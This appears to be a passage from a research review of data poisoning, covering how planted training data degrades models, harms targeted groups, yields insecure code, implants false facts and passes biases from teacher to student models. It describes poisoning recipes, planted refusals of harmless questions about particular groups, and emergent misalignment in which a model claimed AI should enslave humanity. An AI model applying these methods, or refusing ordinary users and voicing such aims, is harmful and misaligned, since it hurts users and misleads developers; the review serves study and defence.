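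Adding layers made divergence much more likely, while widening the layers had little effect. Noise tokens drawn from a set of only five caused more failures than tokens drawn from the whole vocabulary, the kind of noise Ru and colleagues mainly used. The choice of those five tokens made almost no difference. These runs left out a common stabilising technique, normalisation inside the attention layers, so commercial training may be more robust.

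A power law is of little use for predicting this kind of failure, because two runs with the same design and the same noise rate can end quite differently. Divergence is also easy to notice, so the developer would lose time and money but would be unlikely to release the model. Zhang, Garg and colleagues could distinguish divergence caused by noise from divergence caused by an excessive learning rate, the more familiar cause, because runs that failed from noise had much lower peak attention scores (the numbers that determine how much weight the model gives each earlier token).

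How much noise harms a model also depends on what the model learned before pretraining. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) describes models with 160 million parameters that first trained on structured artificial sequences. They reached a lower loss than models that skipped this step, and their advantage grew with the amount of noise. Training first on random sequences hardly helped.

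### Image classifiers and invisible changes

An attacker can do much more severe damage in image recognition by altering pixels too slightly for people to notice, while leaving every label correct. Researchers call this an availability attack, or describe the altered pictures as unlearnable examples. The attacker is usually someone who publishes photographs and alters most or all of them to make them useless to anyone who trains on them without permission. A classifier can learn to label the altered pictures well and still fail on normal ones.

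One explanation is that the classifier learns the wrong features. Neural networks rely partly on faint patterns that people can't see but that help to identify objects. An attacker can add faint cat patterns to a photograph of a dog and keep the label "dog". A classifier trained on many such pictures learns to associate cat patterns with the label "dog", and then misclassifies real cats. Fowl and colleagues supported this account in 2021 by showing that such pictures became useful training data again when relabelled with the class that the network predicted for them. The added patterns evidently held real information about the other class.

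However, *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Huang and colleagues that pictures altered by a standard 20-step method fool a finished classifier but do not mislead one during training. Misleading patterns are therefore not always enough to disrupt training, and how the attacker makes them seems to matter.

The other explanation is that the changes create a shortcut. If every picture of a dog contains one faint pattern and every picture of a cat another, the classifier can get all the training labels right from those patterns alone. Its training loss drops to nearly zero, so further training changes it very little and it learns little about what dogs and cats look like. It then fails on normal pictures because they don't contain the patterns.

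In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu (2021) found that a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, could almost perfectly match the changes made by existing attacks to the labels. Yu then generated simple artificial patterns with the same property, and they did as much damage as the carefully designed changes. Generating them for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, took several seconds instead of dozens of hours. The method in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* uses only linear classifiers to design the changes.

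The shortcut account has stronger support because it led to new attacks that worked. Those attacks show that a shortcut is enough to ruin a classifier, but some attacks may work by teaching the wrong features instead.

### Why this does not carry over to web text

A shortcut works only if it holds for nearly all the training data. If a tenth of the pictures are unaltered, the classifier can't use the added patterns to label them, so it still has to learn what the animals look like. These attacks therefore need an ε close to 1 in the mixture formula, but someone who plants text on the web is limited to values close to 0. Edits to Wikipedia, for example, could reach only about 0.009% of a corpus.

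Changes are also harder to hide in text than in images. An attacker can make a pixel very slightly brighter, but can only replace a word with another word, which a reader or a filter may notice. Attackers on the web also mostly add new text alongside other people's documents, and the model still learns ordinary language from those documents.

General damage at realistic poison rates is therefore probably small. Ru and colleagues measured a 0.2% rise in loss at 5% noise. If that rise shrank in proportion to the rate, 0.1% noise would raise the loss by 0.004%. If it followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5 instead, the rise would be about 0.03%. These extrapolations are rough, and Halder and colleagues warn that their own power law may not hold at very low rates. But they fit the benchmark scores in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, where a model trained on 0.1% polluted data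 did as well as a clean one. On the proportional estimate, planted text at that rate would have to do 250 times as much damage per token as random noise to raise the loss by 1%.

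## How can the damage be confined to one task, topic or group of users?

General damage stays small at realistic poison rates because clean text far outweighs polluted text. On a narrow subject, there may be too little clean text to outweigh it. Suppose 100 polluted documents about a rare disease enter a corpus of a million. They make up only 0.01% of the corpus, but if just 200 other documents discuss the disease, a third of the model's material on it is polluted. An attacker can therefore do serious damage on one topic or task, or for one group of users, with an amount of data that would barely affect the model as a whole. Graf and colleagues raise a similar concern about smaller languages, where polluted text could more easily make up a large share of what is online.

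### Why average scores barely move

Confined damage is also harder to notice. If the affected group makes up a share w of the test cases, and accuracy falls by T points inside the group and C points outside it, the average falls by

$$wT+(1-w)C$$

If pollution lowers a model's accuracy by 30 points for a group that makes up 1% of test cases, without lowering it elsewhere, the model's average accuracy falls by 0.3 points. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, ten would concern the group, and the polluted model would get three more of them wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time can easily score a point higher or lower on a different random set of 1,000 questions, so a drop of 0.3 points would not stand out.

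Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, call T the target damage and C the collateral damage. They define the group by a filter function F, which is 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The target damage is

$$T=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(f_{p}(x)\neq y)-\mathbb{1}(f_{c}(x)\neq y)\;\big|\;F(x)=1\big]$$

where $f_p$ is the polluted model, $f_c$ is the clean one, and each indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the model gets example x wrong. In words, it is the rise in the error rate on new examples from the group. The collateral damage C has the same formula with F(x) = 0. If F selects everyone, this becomes general degradation. If it selects a single example, it becomes an attack on one item, like the one that kept a competitor's bid out of an inbox.

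### How an attacker chooses a group

Jagielski and colleagues assume that the attacker can add examples to the training set but never sees it, and has similar data to practise on. The attacker can choose a group by known attributes, such as age and ethnicity, or by training a stand-in network and clustering examples that the network represents similarly. Clustering usually did more damage, probably because a network can more easily learn a separate rule for examples it already represents similarly. On a small image classifier, the average target damage in the five hardest-hit groups was 18.7 points when clusters were based on raw pixels and 32.7 points when they were based on the network's last layer.

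The polluted examples were ordinary members of the group, all with the same wrong label. The results below are for the larger models, in cases where the attacker added about as many polluted examples as the group already had.

| Task | Polluted examples | Share of training set | Target damage, five hardest-hit groups | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects in photographs | 181 | 0.7% | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
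| Classifying faces by gender | 38 | 0.5% | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 136 | 1.1% | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

Doubling the number of polluted examples raised the target damage for film reviews to 30.3 points. In the photograph task, the formula above gives a fall in average accuracy of about 1.7 points. Three quarters of that fall comes from the collateral damage, so a tester who noticed it would learn little about which group was targeted.

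These figures are close to a worst case, because they cover only the groups that proved most vulnerable and the attacker's stand-in network had the same design as the real model. When Jagielski and colleagues chose the photograph clusters with a different network, the target damage was only about 16 points.

Attacks on groups defined by known attributes show who might be affected. In a task that predicts income from census data, accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. In the gender task, accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 fell from 100% to 60%. The drop was exactly 40 points at all three doses, which suggests that the test set contained only a handful of such people. The model's only input in this task was pixels, so an attack can single out an ethnic group even if the data don't list ethnicity.

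A proof by Jagielski and colleagues also helps explain why small groups are vulnerable. If n training examples divide into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k of them. An attacker who adds the same number with the opposite label leaves the algorithm with two equally plausible versions of that group. With 25,000 examples and 100 groups, this takes at most 250 polluted examples. The proof applies to algorithms that treat each group separately, which neural networks do only in part. No group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many polluted examples as genuine ones.

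### False claims about medicine

In a 2025 article in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues at New York University tested an attack on specific medical topics in language model pretraining data. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in the Pile, a public pretraining corpus, referred to these topics. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation, used it to replace 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields, and trained models on the altered corpus.

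The polluted models gave more false answers on the targeted topics, yet they did about as well as clean control models on five standard medical benchmarks. Small group size can explain only part of this, because the polluted models also gave more harmful answers on untargeted medical topics. Another likely reason is that medical benchmarks consist mostly of multiple-choice exam questions, and a model may choose the right option but still give dangerous advice when it writes freely.

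When the researchers reduced the misinformation to 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers still contained false information. The pollution accounts for only part of these errors, because a clean model would also make some mistakes, but TechSpot doesn't give a figure for one. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that the risk of medical harm was significantly greater at this level of pollution.

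The team estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles totaling 20 million tokens and cost under $100. NYU Langone describes GPT-4 and Llama 2 as targets of the simulated attack, but according to TechSpot, the team altered copies of the Pile and only estimated the figures for Llama 2.

### Worse service for one group of users

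A model can also treat people unequally by refusing to answer them, without telling them anything false. Developers train assistants to refuse dangerous requests. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) used the same kind of training to make models refuse harmless questions about men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers.

The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how a finished model behaves, for each target. The 10,000 training examples included 8,500 general instructions, 300 safety examples and 1,200 attack examples. The attack examples paired questions the model should refuse with nearly identical questions it should answer. It learned, for instance, to refuse a question about men but answer the same question about women. These pairs taught the model to react to the group rather than the subject of the question.

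On average, the four models refused between 88% and 91% of questions about the targets, but only about 2% of unrelated questions. Their general helpfulness scores were similar to those of clean models. When 2% of the training data was polluted instead of 12%, one of the models still refused 68% of the targeted questions. A narrower target took even less polluted data. With about 20 polluted examples in a set of 10,000, or 0.2%, the same model refused 73% of questions about the Democratic Party's health policy.

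Al Mamun and colleagues tested conditions that favour the attacker. They made 100 passes through the training data, far more than is usual, and their attacker publishes the finished adapter for others to download. Someone who only slips examples into another developer's dataset cannot control how long training lasts.

They then measured how unequally applications built on polluted models served different groups. In each test, they submitted the same requests twice, changing only the user's group. They reported the demographic parity difference, which is the gap between groups in the share of people who get a positive outcome.

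- **Medical advice:** They further trained a polluted model on 10,000 exchanges between doctors and patients. With 1% polluted data in the earlier stage, it refused 23% of questions from patients who gave their ethnicity as South Asian, and almost none from other patients.
- **CV screening:** A model summarised each CV and then judged the candidate from the summary. The researchers trained it to refuse to summarise CVs from Stanford graduates, which left those candidates with no qualifications to judge. With 1% polluted data, it rejected 27% of suitable Stanford graduates, but only 2% when the same CVs named another university.

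A patient who gets a refusal can't see that someone else got an answer to the same question. The operator might not notice either. If South Asian patients made up 5% of users, a refusal rate of 23% among them would raise the overall rate by just over one percentage point.

Some groups can be recognised by how they write. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) studied one dialect, African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They had GPT-4o write prompts in AAVE with toxic replies based on ten racial stereotypes. They added between 4 and 200 of these examples to about 4,000 or 15,000 ordinary instructions, and trained two Llama models on the mixture. A classifier then scored the toxicity (given here out of 100) of the models' answers to prompts in AAVE and to the same prompts in standard English.

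| Polluted examples | Poison rate | 1 billion parameters: AAVE | 1 billion: standard English | 3 billion parameters: AAVE | 3 billion: standard English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0.33% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.66% | 4.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1% | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 1.31% | 66.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
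| 200 | 5% | 23.8 | 11.5 | 35.1 | 4.5 |

At the highest dose, both models became much more toxic towards the dialect than towards standard English. At lower doses, the results were erratic. In the larger model, 50 polluted examples raised the dialect score to 16.6, but with 100 it was only 1.5, lower than with no pollution. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but at a dose of 1.31% the smaller model scored 66.1 and the larger one 2.4. With only one figure for each condition, it is impossible to tell how much of this variation is due to chance.

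GPT-4o also checked the answers for stereotypes, because polite answers can still contain them. It found them in 72% of the larger Llama model's answers at the 5% dose. For a third model, Qwen, however, the share stayed between 32% and 42% whether training included 4 polluted examples or 200. Either four examples were enough for nearly the full effect, or most of what GPT-4o flagged had little to do with the pollution.

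*Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) provides clearer evidence that ordinary tests miss stereotypes. The attack involved training models on harmless-looking text that carried a hidden slant about religion, race or social class. The share of open-ended answers that GPT-4o judged to be biased rose from about 20% by 26 to 62 percentage points. Scores on science, mathematics and coding benchmarks typically changed by no more than 0.1 points.

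### Less secure code

Code can pass every functional test and still have security vulnerabilities, so a model can become worse at writing secure code without scoring much lower on coding benchmarks. Models also write a lot of insecure code even when no one has poisoned their training data. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an analysis that found vulnerabilities in at least 62% of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models.

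In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) replaced secure solutions in the training data of three small models with insecure ones that did the same job. The task descriptions did not change, and the attack used no trigger. The study built on *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023), in which Improta and three colleagues polluted about 3% of a training set. In the 2025 study, scores for code quality hardly changed as the polluted share varied from 0% to 20%. Those scores measure how closely the output resembles a reference solution, so they are a poor measure of security.

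Inspecting the data didn't help much either. At 5% pollution, a scanner that looks for known weaknesses found 35 of the 60 polluted examples but also flagged 80 clean ones. Improta's experiments tested code quality and how hard the pollution is to detect. They didn't measure how much harm it does, because they didn't track how often the polluted models wrote insecure code.

In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) polluted a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The planted behaviour depended on how the user's existing code was formatted, so it targeted only developers who followed one style. In a test on real programs, the polluted model wrote code that failed to check its input properly in 90.9% of cases with that formatting and 5.8% without it. The original model did so in 3.4% of cases either way.

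The attack also weakened the model's general coding ability, though. Its scores on two benchmarks fell from 85.4% to 80.0% and from 90.5% to 83.6%, both larger drops than the "less than 5%" in the paper's abstract. A version that left databases open to attack fell to 73.8% on the first benchmark. Tran and colleagues found that training on a mix of polluted and ordinary code had little effect, so they trained in two separate stages. This requires control over the training itself, which someone who only pollutes a dataset doesn't have.

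An increase in insecure code does not by itself show that a model's training data was polluted. *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, reports that further training on text unrelated to code made models write more vulnerable programs, even when the programs still worked. The increase was larger when the text was toxic.

### Where the damage spread

In all of these attacks, the model has to recognise from the prompt whether the target is involved and learn to limit the planted behaviour to those prompts. Paired examples seem to help it learn that limit. Al Mamun and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both trained on near-identical prompts with and without the target, and in both cases the planted behaviour itself stayed mostly confined to the target. Abbas and colleagues used ordinary instructions in standard English instead of such pairs, and the toxicity spread beyond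 the target dialect. In Mistral, a model with 7 billion parameters, a 1% dose raised the score to 10.8 for the dialect and to 9.5 for standard English. Polluted models also used racial slurs that were not in the training examples, in reply to prompts that the clean models had refused. The studies differ in too many other ways to show that the pairs were what confined the behaviour.

Narrow training can have effects far outside its subject. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the article (2026), the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers included the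 claim that AI should enslave humanity.

The apparent purpose of the code seems to matter more than the code itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the original experiment used 6,000 examples, and that most of the spread disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The paper also found that four unrelated kinds of harmful training acted on the same small set of internal features, which the model had before that training. Blocking those features during training reduced the rate of broadly harmful answers from 27.7% to zero.

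*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* suggests that the damage spreads because general misbehaviour is a more stable solution than misbehaviour on one subject, and easier to learn. Models can still learn the narrow kind. In a research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the same team trained a model to give bad medical advice and kept the misbehaviour from spreading by penalising any change in its behaviour on other subjects. An attacker who controls only the data can't add such a penalty, although paired examples may achieve part of the same effect. The explanation for the spread remains unsettled because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, researchers have tested the competing accounts on different models and data, so the results don't show which is right.

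Harm may be less likely to spread this far when polluted examples are a small part of the dataset. Betley and colleagues trained on a dataset of insecure code, while most of the confined attacks above polluted between 0.1% and 12% of the data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) mixed correct and incorrect examples and found that how far the harm spread depended on the share that were incorrect.

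## How does polluted data change a model's opinions and factual beliefs?

Whether a language model recommends Citroën or names the wrong capital of France depends on the probabilities it gives to competing continuations of a prompt, not on a separate store of opinions. Researchers usually use "belief" to mean a model's stable tendency to give one statement a higher probability than its rival. Polluted data shifts that tendency by changing how often each statement appears in training.

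### How repetition shifts probabilities

Suppose 20 documents in a corpus compare the seats of two cars, and 12 favour Renault while 8 favour Citroën. If the model gives "Citroën" a probability p after such a comparison begins, these documents contribute

$$-8\log p-12\log(1-p)$$

to the training loss. The loss is lowest at p = 8/20, or 40%. If someone adds 20 documents that favour Citroën, the best value becomes 28/40, or 70%. In general, with n clean documents, c of which already agree with the planted claim, k planted documents move the best probability from c/n to

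$$p=\frac{c+k}{n+k}$$

As in the example of the rare disease, documents on other subjects don't count.

Real models only roughly follow the fraction, because they also learn from related statements that are worded differently. Krestnikov (2026) tested how far frequency alone determines which answer a model favors in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. He trained small models from scratch on mathematical problems with both right and wrong solutions. When half the solutions were wrong and each wrong one contained its own random mistake, a model with 86 million parameters gave the right solutions 59.0% of the probability. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, the right ones got only 49.3%, in a comparison limited to solutions of equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast.

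The model's preference for the consistent rule's answers also rose quickly with repetition. The model preferred the false answer in 72% of comparisons when the rule produced 60% of the solutions, and in 90% when it produced 80%. Planted claims resemble this rule more than random mistakes, because an attacker repeats one message while honest errors vary. However, a different false rule, which altered only one step of each calculation, competed somewhat less well against the right answers, and Krestnikov could not explain why.

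The style of training texts also influences what a model believes, alongside frequency. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found that when training texts conflict, models learn faster from formal texts and from those with fewer spelling mistakes, and favour what these texts claim. The preference was stronger in larger models. They traced it to models giving more weight to features that usually accompany claims most of the texts support. A planted document could therefore count for more or less than one document in the formula above.

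These effects can occur without a trigger. Planted text about Citroën teaches the model to associate the planted answer with ordinary questions about cars, so anyone who asks such a question recreates the context in which the model learned that answer.

### Preferences, false facts and slants

The amount of clean text that contradicts a planted claim depends on the kind of belief. For a preference between two products, clean text is often sparse and divided, so there may be no settled view to overcome. For a fact such as the height of Mount Everest, nearly all clean text agrees, and the planted claim has to outweigh it. Facts about recent or obscure events fall in between, because the corpus may hardly mention them.

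A general slant differs from both because it doesn't have to depend on any particular statement. A model might suggest a meat dish whenever it summarises a vegetarian recipe, or describe one government's policies more warmly than another's, without writing anything false. The planted documents can each cover a different topic as long as they share the same slant. Testers then have to judge many open-ended answers instead of comparing two fixed ones, which may be why the most controlled experiments are about products and facts.

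### One hundred planted comparisons

Zhang and colleagues tested both preferences and false facts. For preferences, they chose 50 pairs of competing products or companies, such as HP and Epson or Netflix and Amazon Prime Video, and randomly picked one of each pair to favour. For facts, they chose 50 comparisons and always favoured the wrong answer, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that Napoleon was born before Julius Caesar. GPT-4o wrote 50 questions for each of the 100 comparisons, each with one answer supporting the favoured side and one supporting the other. The researchers used 40 questions per comparison for the polluted documents and held back 10 for testing.

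They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Short dialogues with the planted answers made up 0.1% of those tokens. All 100 comparisons appear to have shared that 0.1%. If so, each planted belief accounted for about a million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus, and each dialogue appeared hundreds of times in training.

After post-training, the researchers gave each model the held-back questions and compared the probabilities of the two prepared answers. The attack counted as a success on a question if

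$$p(\text{planted answer}\mid\text{question})>p(\text{other answer}\mid\text{question})$$

They then subtracted the success rate of an unpolluted model of the same size. The polluted models favoured the planted side more often for both products and facts. The paper charts the increases without exact values, on a scale that ends at 25 percentage points. A 25-point increase would mean that the planted answer was more likely on 125 more of the 500 held-back questions of each kind. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between the increases and model size.

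The score shows which answer is ahead but not by how much. If HP and Epson were nearly tied in a model, a tiny shift would count as a full success. If Everest had a large lead over Mont Blanc, the planted text could reduce that lead a great deal without changing the score. The held-back questions also named the same two rivals as the training questions, so they tested new wordings of a comparison but not whether a model would mention HP when someone simply asked for a printer.

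The models' free-form answers are some evidence that the effect went beyond the prepared sentences. When asked whether Texas is larger than California, the polluted 7-billion-parameter model answered no, and gave the area of Texas as 121,500 square miles and that of California as 126,500. The real figures are about 269,000 and 164,000. Before post-training, a polluted model of the same size also recommended HP over Epson for high-volume printing and gave reasons, such as HP's wider range of printers. Each of these is a single example that the researchers selected.

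The false facts may have been easier to teach to these models than to a commercial one. The researchers used only about 5% of the usual training data, so the models had seen fewer true statements about mountains, for example, that could outweigh a false one. Their clean models averaged 47% to 51% on eight benchmarks, compared with 56% and 63% for two fully trained models of the same family.

### Repeating false facts to a finished model

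A finished model has already learned the true version of common facts, so continued pretraining is a harder test of whether repetition can replace it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) chose 52 well-established facts and paired each with a plausible error, such as Marseille as the capital of France, a tiger as the fastest animal, or 78 as the atomic number of gold. They wrote both versions in many styles, including news, encyclopedia and forum posts, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on these texts. One pass took about 12,000 steps of four texts each, or roughly 900 texts for every fact.

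The training set contained only texts about these facts. The paper's "poison ratio" is the share of those texts that are false, so it is much closer to the fraction in the formula above than to a poison rate in a whole corpus. At a poison ratio of 10%, the model was still trained on nine true statements about a fact for every false one.

Churina and colleagues classified the models' written answers as correct, false or ambiguous. They also measured the preference directly, as a difference in log-likelihood:

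$$\Delta LL=\log p(\text{true answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{false answer}\mid\text{prompt})$$

If a model gives "puck" a probability of 80% and "ball" 10%, the difference is log 8, or about 2.1. If the two swap places, it is −2.1. The researchers followed the preference through the network using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the intermediate result at each layer. This shows which answer would be ahead if the model stopped there. The last two columns below give the average lead at the end of the 3-billion-parameter model, first as a difference in raw scores and then as odds.

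| False share of the texts | False answers, all model sizes | Average difference in the final layers | Equivalent odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 | 20 to 55 to 1 for the true answer |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 | 4.5 to 1 for the false answer |
| 90% | over 55% | −4.5 | 90 to 1 for the false answer |
| 100% | over 55%, about 64% at most | −7.3 | 1,500 to 1 for the false answer |

The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for all mixtures from 50% to 100% false, but that figure is too high for the 50% mixture. In that mixture, the average score favoured the false answer, although fewer than a third of the written answers were false. Results also varied widely between facts, and the model kept the true answer for some of them even when every text was false.

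Ambiguous answers stayed at about 25% to 35% throughout, so extra false texts mostly turned correct answers into false ones rather than ambiguous ones. The changes were often abrupt. A model might prefer the true answer for many steps and then switch within a few. With only false texts, the shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, but the batch size it reports allows up to a million.

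The switch happened late in the network. In the 36-layer, 3-billion-parameter model, "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" until about layer 28 and then fell far behind. Copying a clean model's internal state into a late layer restored the true answer for up to 56.8% of the questions whose answers had flipped. This suggests that polluted training often leaves much of the processing that produces a true answer intact and overrides it near the output. The copying worked less well where the false preference was stronger.

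Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, also found the conflict near the output. They invented 2,000 people and gave half of them two biographies that disagreed, for instance about which university the person had attended. In a 48-layer model trained on both versions, uncertainty about the answer fell through the middle layers, as it did in a model trained on only one version. From layer 40 on it rose again, while in the other model it kept falling. Three other models showed the same pattern. So when the two versions appeared equally often, the model ended up uncertain between them, as the simple fraction would predict.

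The false facts in the Churina experiment spread beyond the training texts. Early in training, some polluted models produced fluent explanations for their errors, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has four protons. Later the explanations broke down into repeated phrases, though the false answers remained. The models also gave fewer correct answers to questions in Russian, but more of the wrong answers were ambiguous.

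The models' general abilities also suffered. According to the abstract, overall performance stayed intact, but scores on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, fell sharply in every polluted condition, and much further than in models that had continued training without false facts. The training set contained only several hundred restatements of each of 52 facts, so the result is probably close to a worst case. A developer who updates a model on a year of news would mix any planted claim with much unrelated text.

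### How deeply models hold implanted facts

A model may repeat a false claim when asked about it and still reason as if the claim were untrue. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) therefore measured "belief depth", meaning whether a model uses an implanted fact in related tasks, whether it keeps to the fact when challenged, and whether the fact looks like genuine knowledge inside the network. They were studying how developers might control a model's beliefs for safety, but their main method is the same as polluted continued pretraining.

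For each false fact, researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3, an assistant with 70 billion parameters, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They implanted 24 false facts this way, one at a time, and sorted them by plausibility.

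| Kind of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data end | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Flagrant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

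The implanted facts affected tasks that never mentioned them. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used the higher figure when it wrote code for a smart oven and took it into account when it estimated a bakery's equipment maintenance costs. Training on varied documents produced much broader effects than training on paraphrases of a single description.

The model also kept agreeing with most of the implanted facts when challenged. Telling it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles lowered its agreement only slightly. When the researchers had a second model argue against each fact for four rounds, the trained model often defended the fact with details from the planted documents. In a separate test on Qwen3, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference. In one case,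 the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but it still chose 450°F.

Putting the same claims in the model's instructions, without training, worked well in ordinary tasks but often failed when someone challenged the claims. This difference shows that training on planted text can do more than teach a model to repeat a phrase on request.

Training implanted flagrant falsehoods less firmly. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal state to sort statements into true and false. Standard probes classified most implanted falsehoods as true, except for the most flagrant ones.

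The researchers trained a stricter probe specifically to find implanted falsehoods, and it detected most of them in a smaller Llama model. It missed all the false events from after the end of the training data and three of the five from before. The model doesn't necessarily reject a claim that such a probe detects, because the probe may respond to traces of how the documents were written. For example, the planted documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web text.

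Plausibility therefore seems to limit what an attacker can achieve, and a new event is an easier target than a law of physics. *Layer of Truth* offers partial evidence against this, because it found that beliefs about concrete, familiar facts shifted more than beliefs about specialised ones. But its false alternatives were all plausible by design, and its training set contained only the disputed facts.

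Slocum and colleagues made planted documents half of the additional training data, a very high share. The model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated conversations unless they mixed in ordinary web pages and put a marker at the start of each planted document. Their results show how firmly a model can hold a planted belief after concentrated training, but provide little evidence about what a few hundred pages in a large corpus would do.

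### How a student inherits a bias

Developers often build a small, cheap model (the student) by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model (the teacher). As with other model-written data, a bias in the teacher's outputs can pass to the student.

In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a bias passes from a teacher model to a student model trained on its answers. They assumed an attacker working through a few of the contractors who write example answers for post-training. The teacher, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, was trained on 10,000 examples from 20 tasks. The student had 2 billion parameters and learned from the teacher's answers to 5,000 requests from ten other tasks. The planted bias was a recommendation for an invented company called Gibble, added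 to an otherwise useful answer.

One version used 50 polluted examples from a variety of tasks, to spread the advertisement as widely as possible. The other used 25, all from a single task, summarising product reviews. Clean models never mentioned Gibble. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Attack and test | Teacher's answers with the advertisement | Student's answers with the advertisement |
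|---|---|---|
| 50 examples: tasks used to train the student | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 examples: tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |
| 25 examples: review summaries | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 examples: other tasks | 0% | 0% |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies bias. The increase is large and clear on new tasks, but the 7.5-point increase on review summaries could be due to chance, because the reported spread was 9.8 points for the teacher and 7.2 for the student.

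Much of the amplification probably comes from the larger number of polluted examples in the student's training data. The advertisement appeared in 0.5% of the teacher's training examples, but the teacher put it into about 69% of its answers. The student was therefore trained on roughly 3,500 polluted examples out of 5,000, spread over ten tasks, which would teach it to include the advertisement in answers generally. In the narrower attack, the 25 original examples became about 350, all still within one task.

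The attack also worked with models from the Qwen family, and with students trained on both the teacher's text and its probabilities for each token. Adding the probabilities raised the advertisement rate by up to 4 points. The polluted models scored close to clean models on five subjects from a standard knowledge test. The researchers also planted two slants of the general kind: one set children's poems in particular regions of the United States, and the other added meat dishes to recipe summaries. These results come from post-training data, where pollution has a stronger effect.

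### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A search for "Gibble" in the student's training set would have found thousands of advertisements. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered that a trait can also pass from teacher to student through data that never mention it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher is told to love cats and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard answers that contain anything but numbers and separators, and train the student on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before training.

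Cloud and colleagues explained this by a shared starting point. In a simplified version of the argument, teacher and student begin with the same parameters θ₀, and the teacher's love of cats is a small change Δ to them. For any prompt, even a list of numbers, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each parameter. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by

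$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$$

and the overlap between this move and the teacher's change is

$$\delta\cdot\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

So a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. The argument fails for a model with different parameters, where Δ would not represent a love of cats. It also guarantees only the overall direction, so the student might pick up parts of Δ that have nothing to do with cats.

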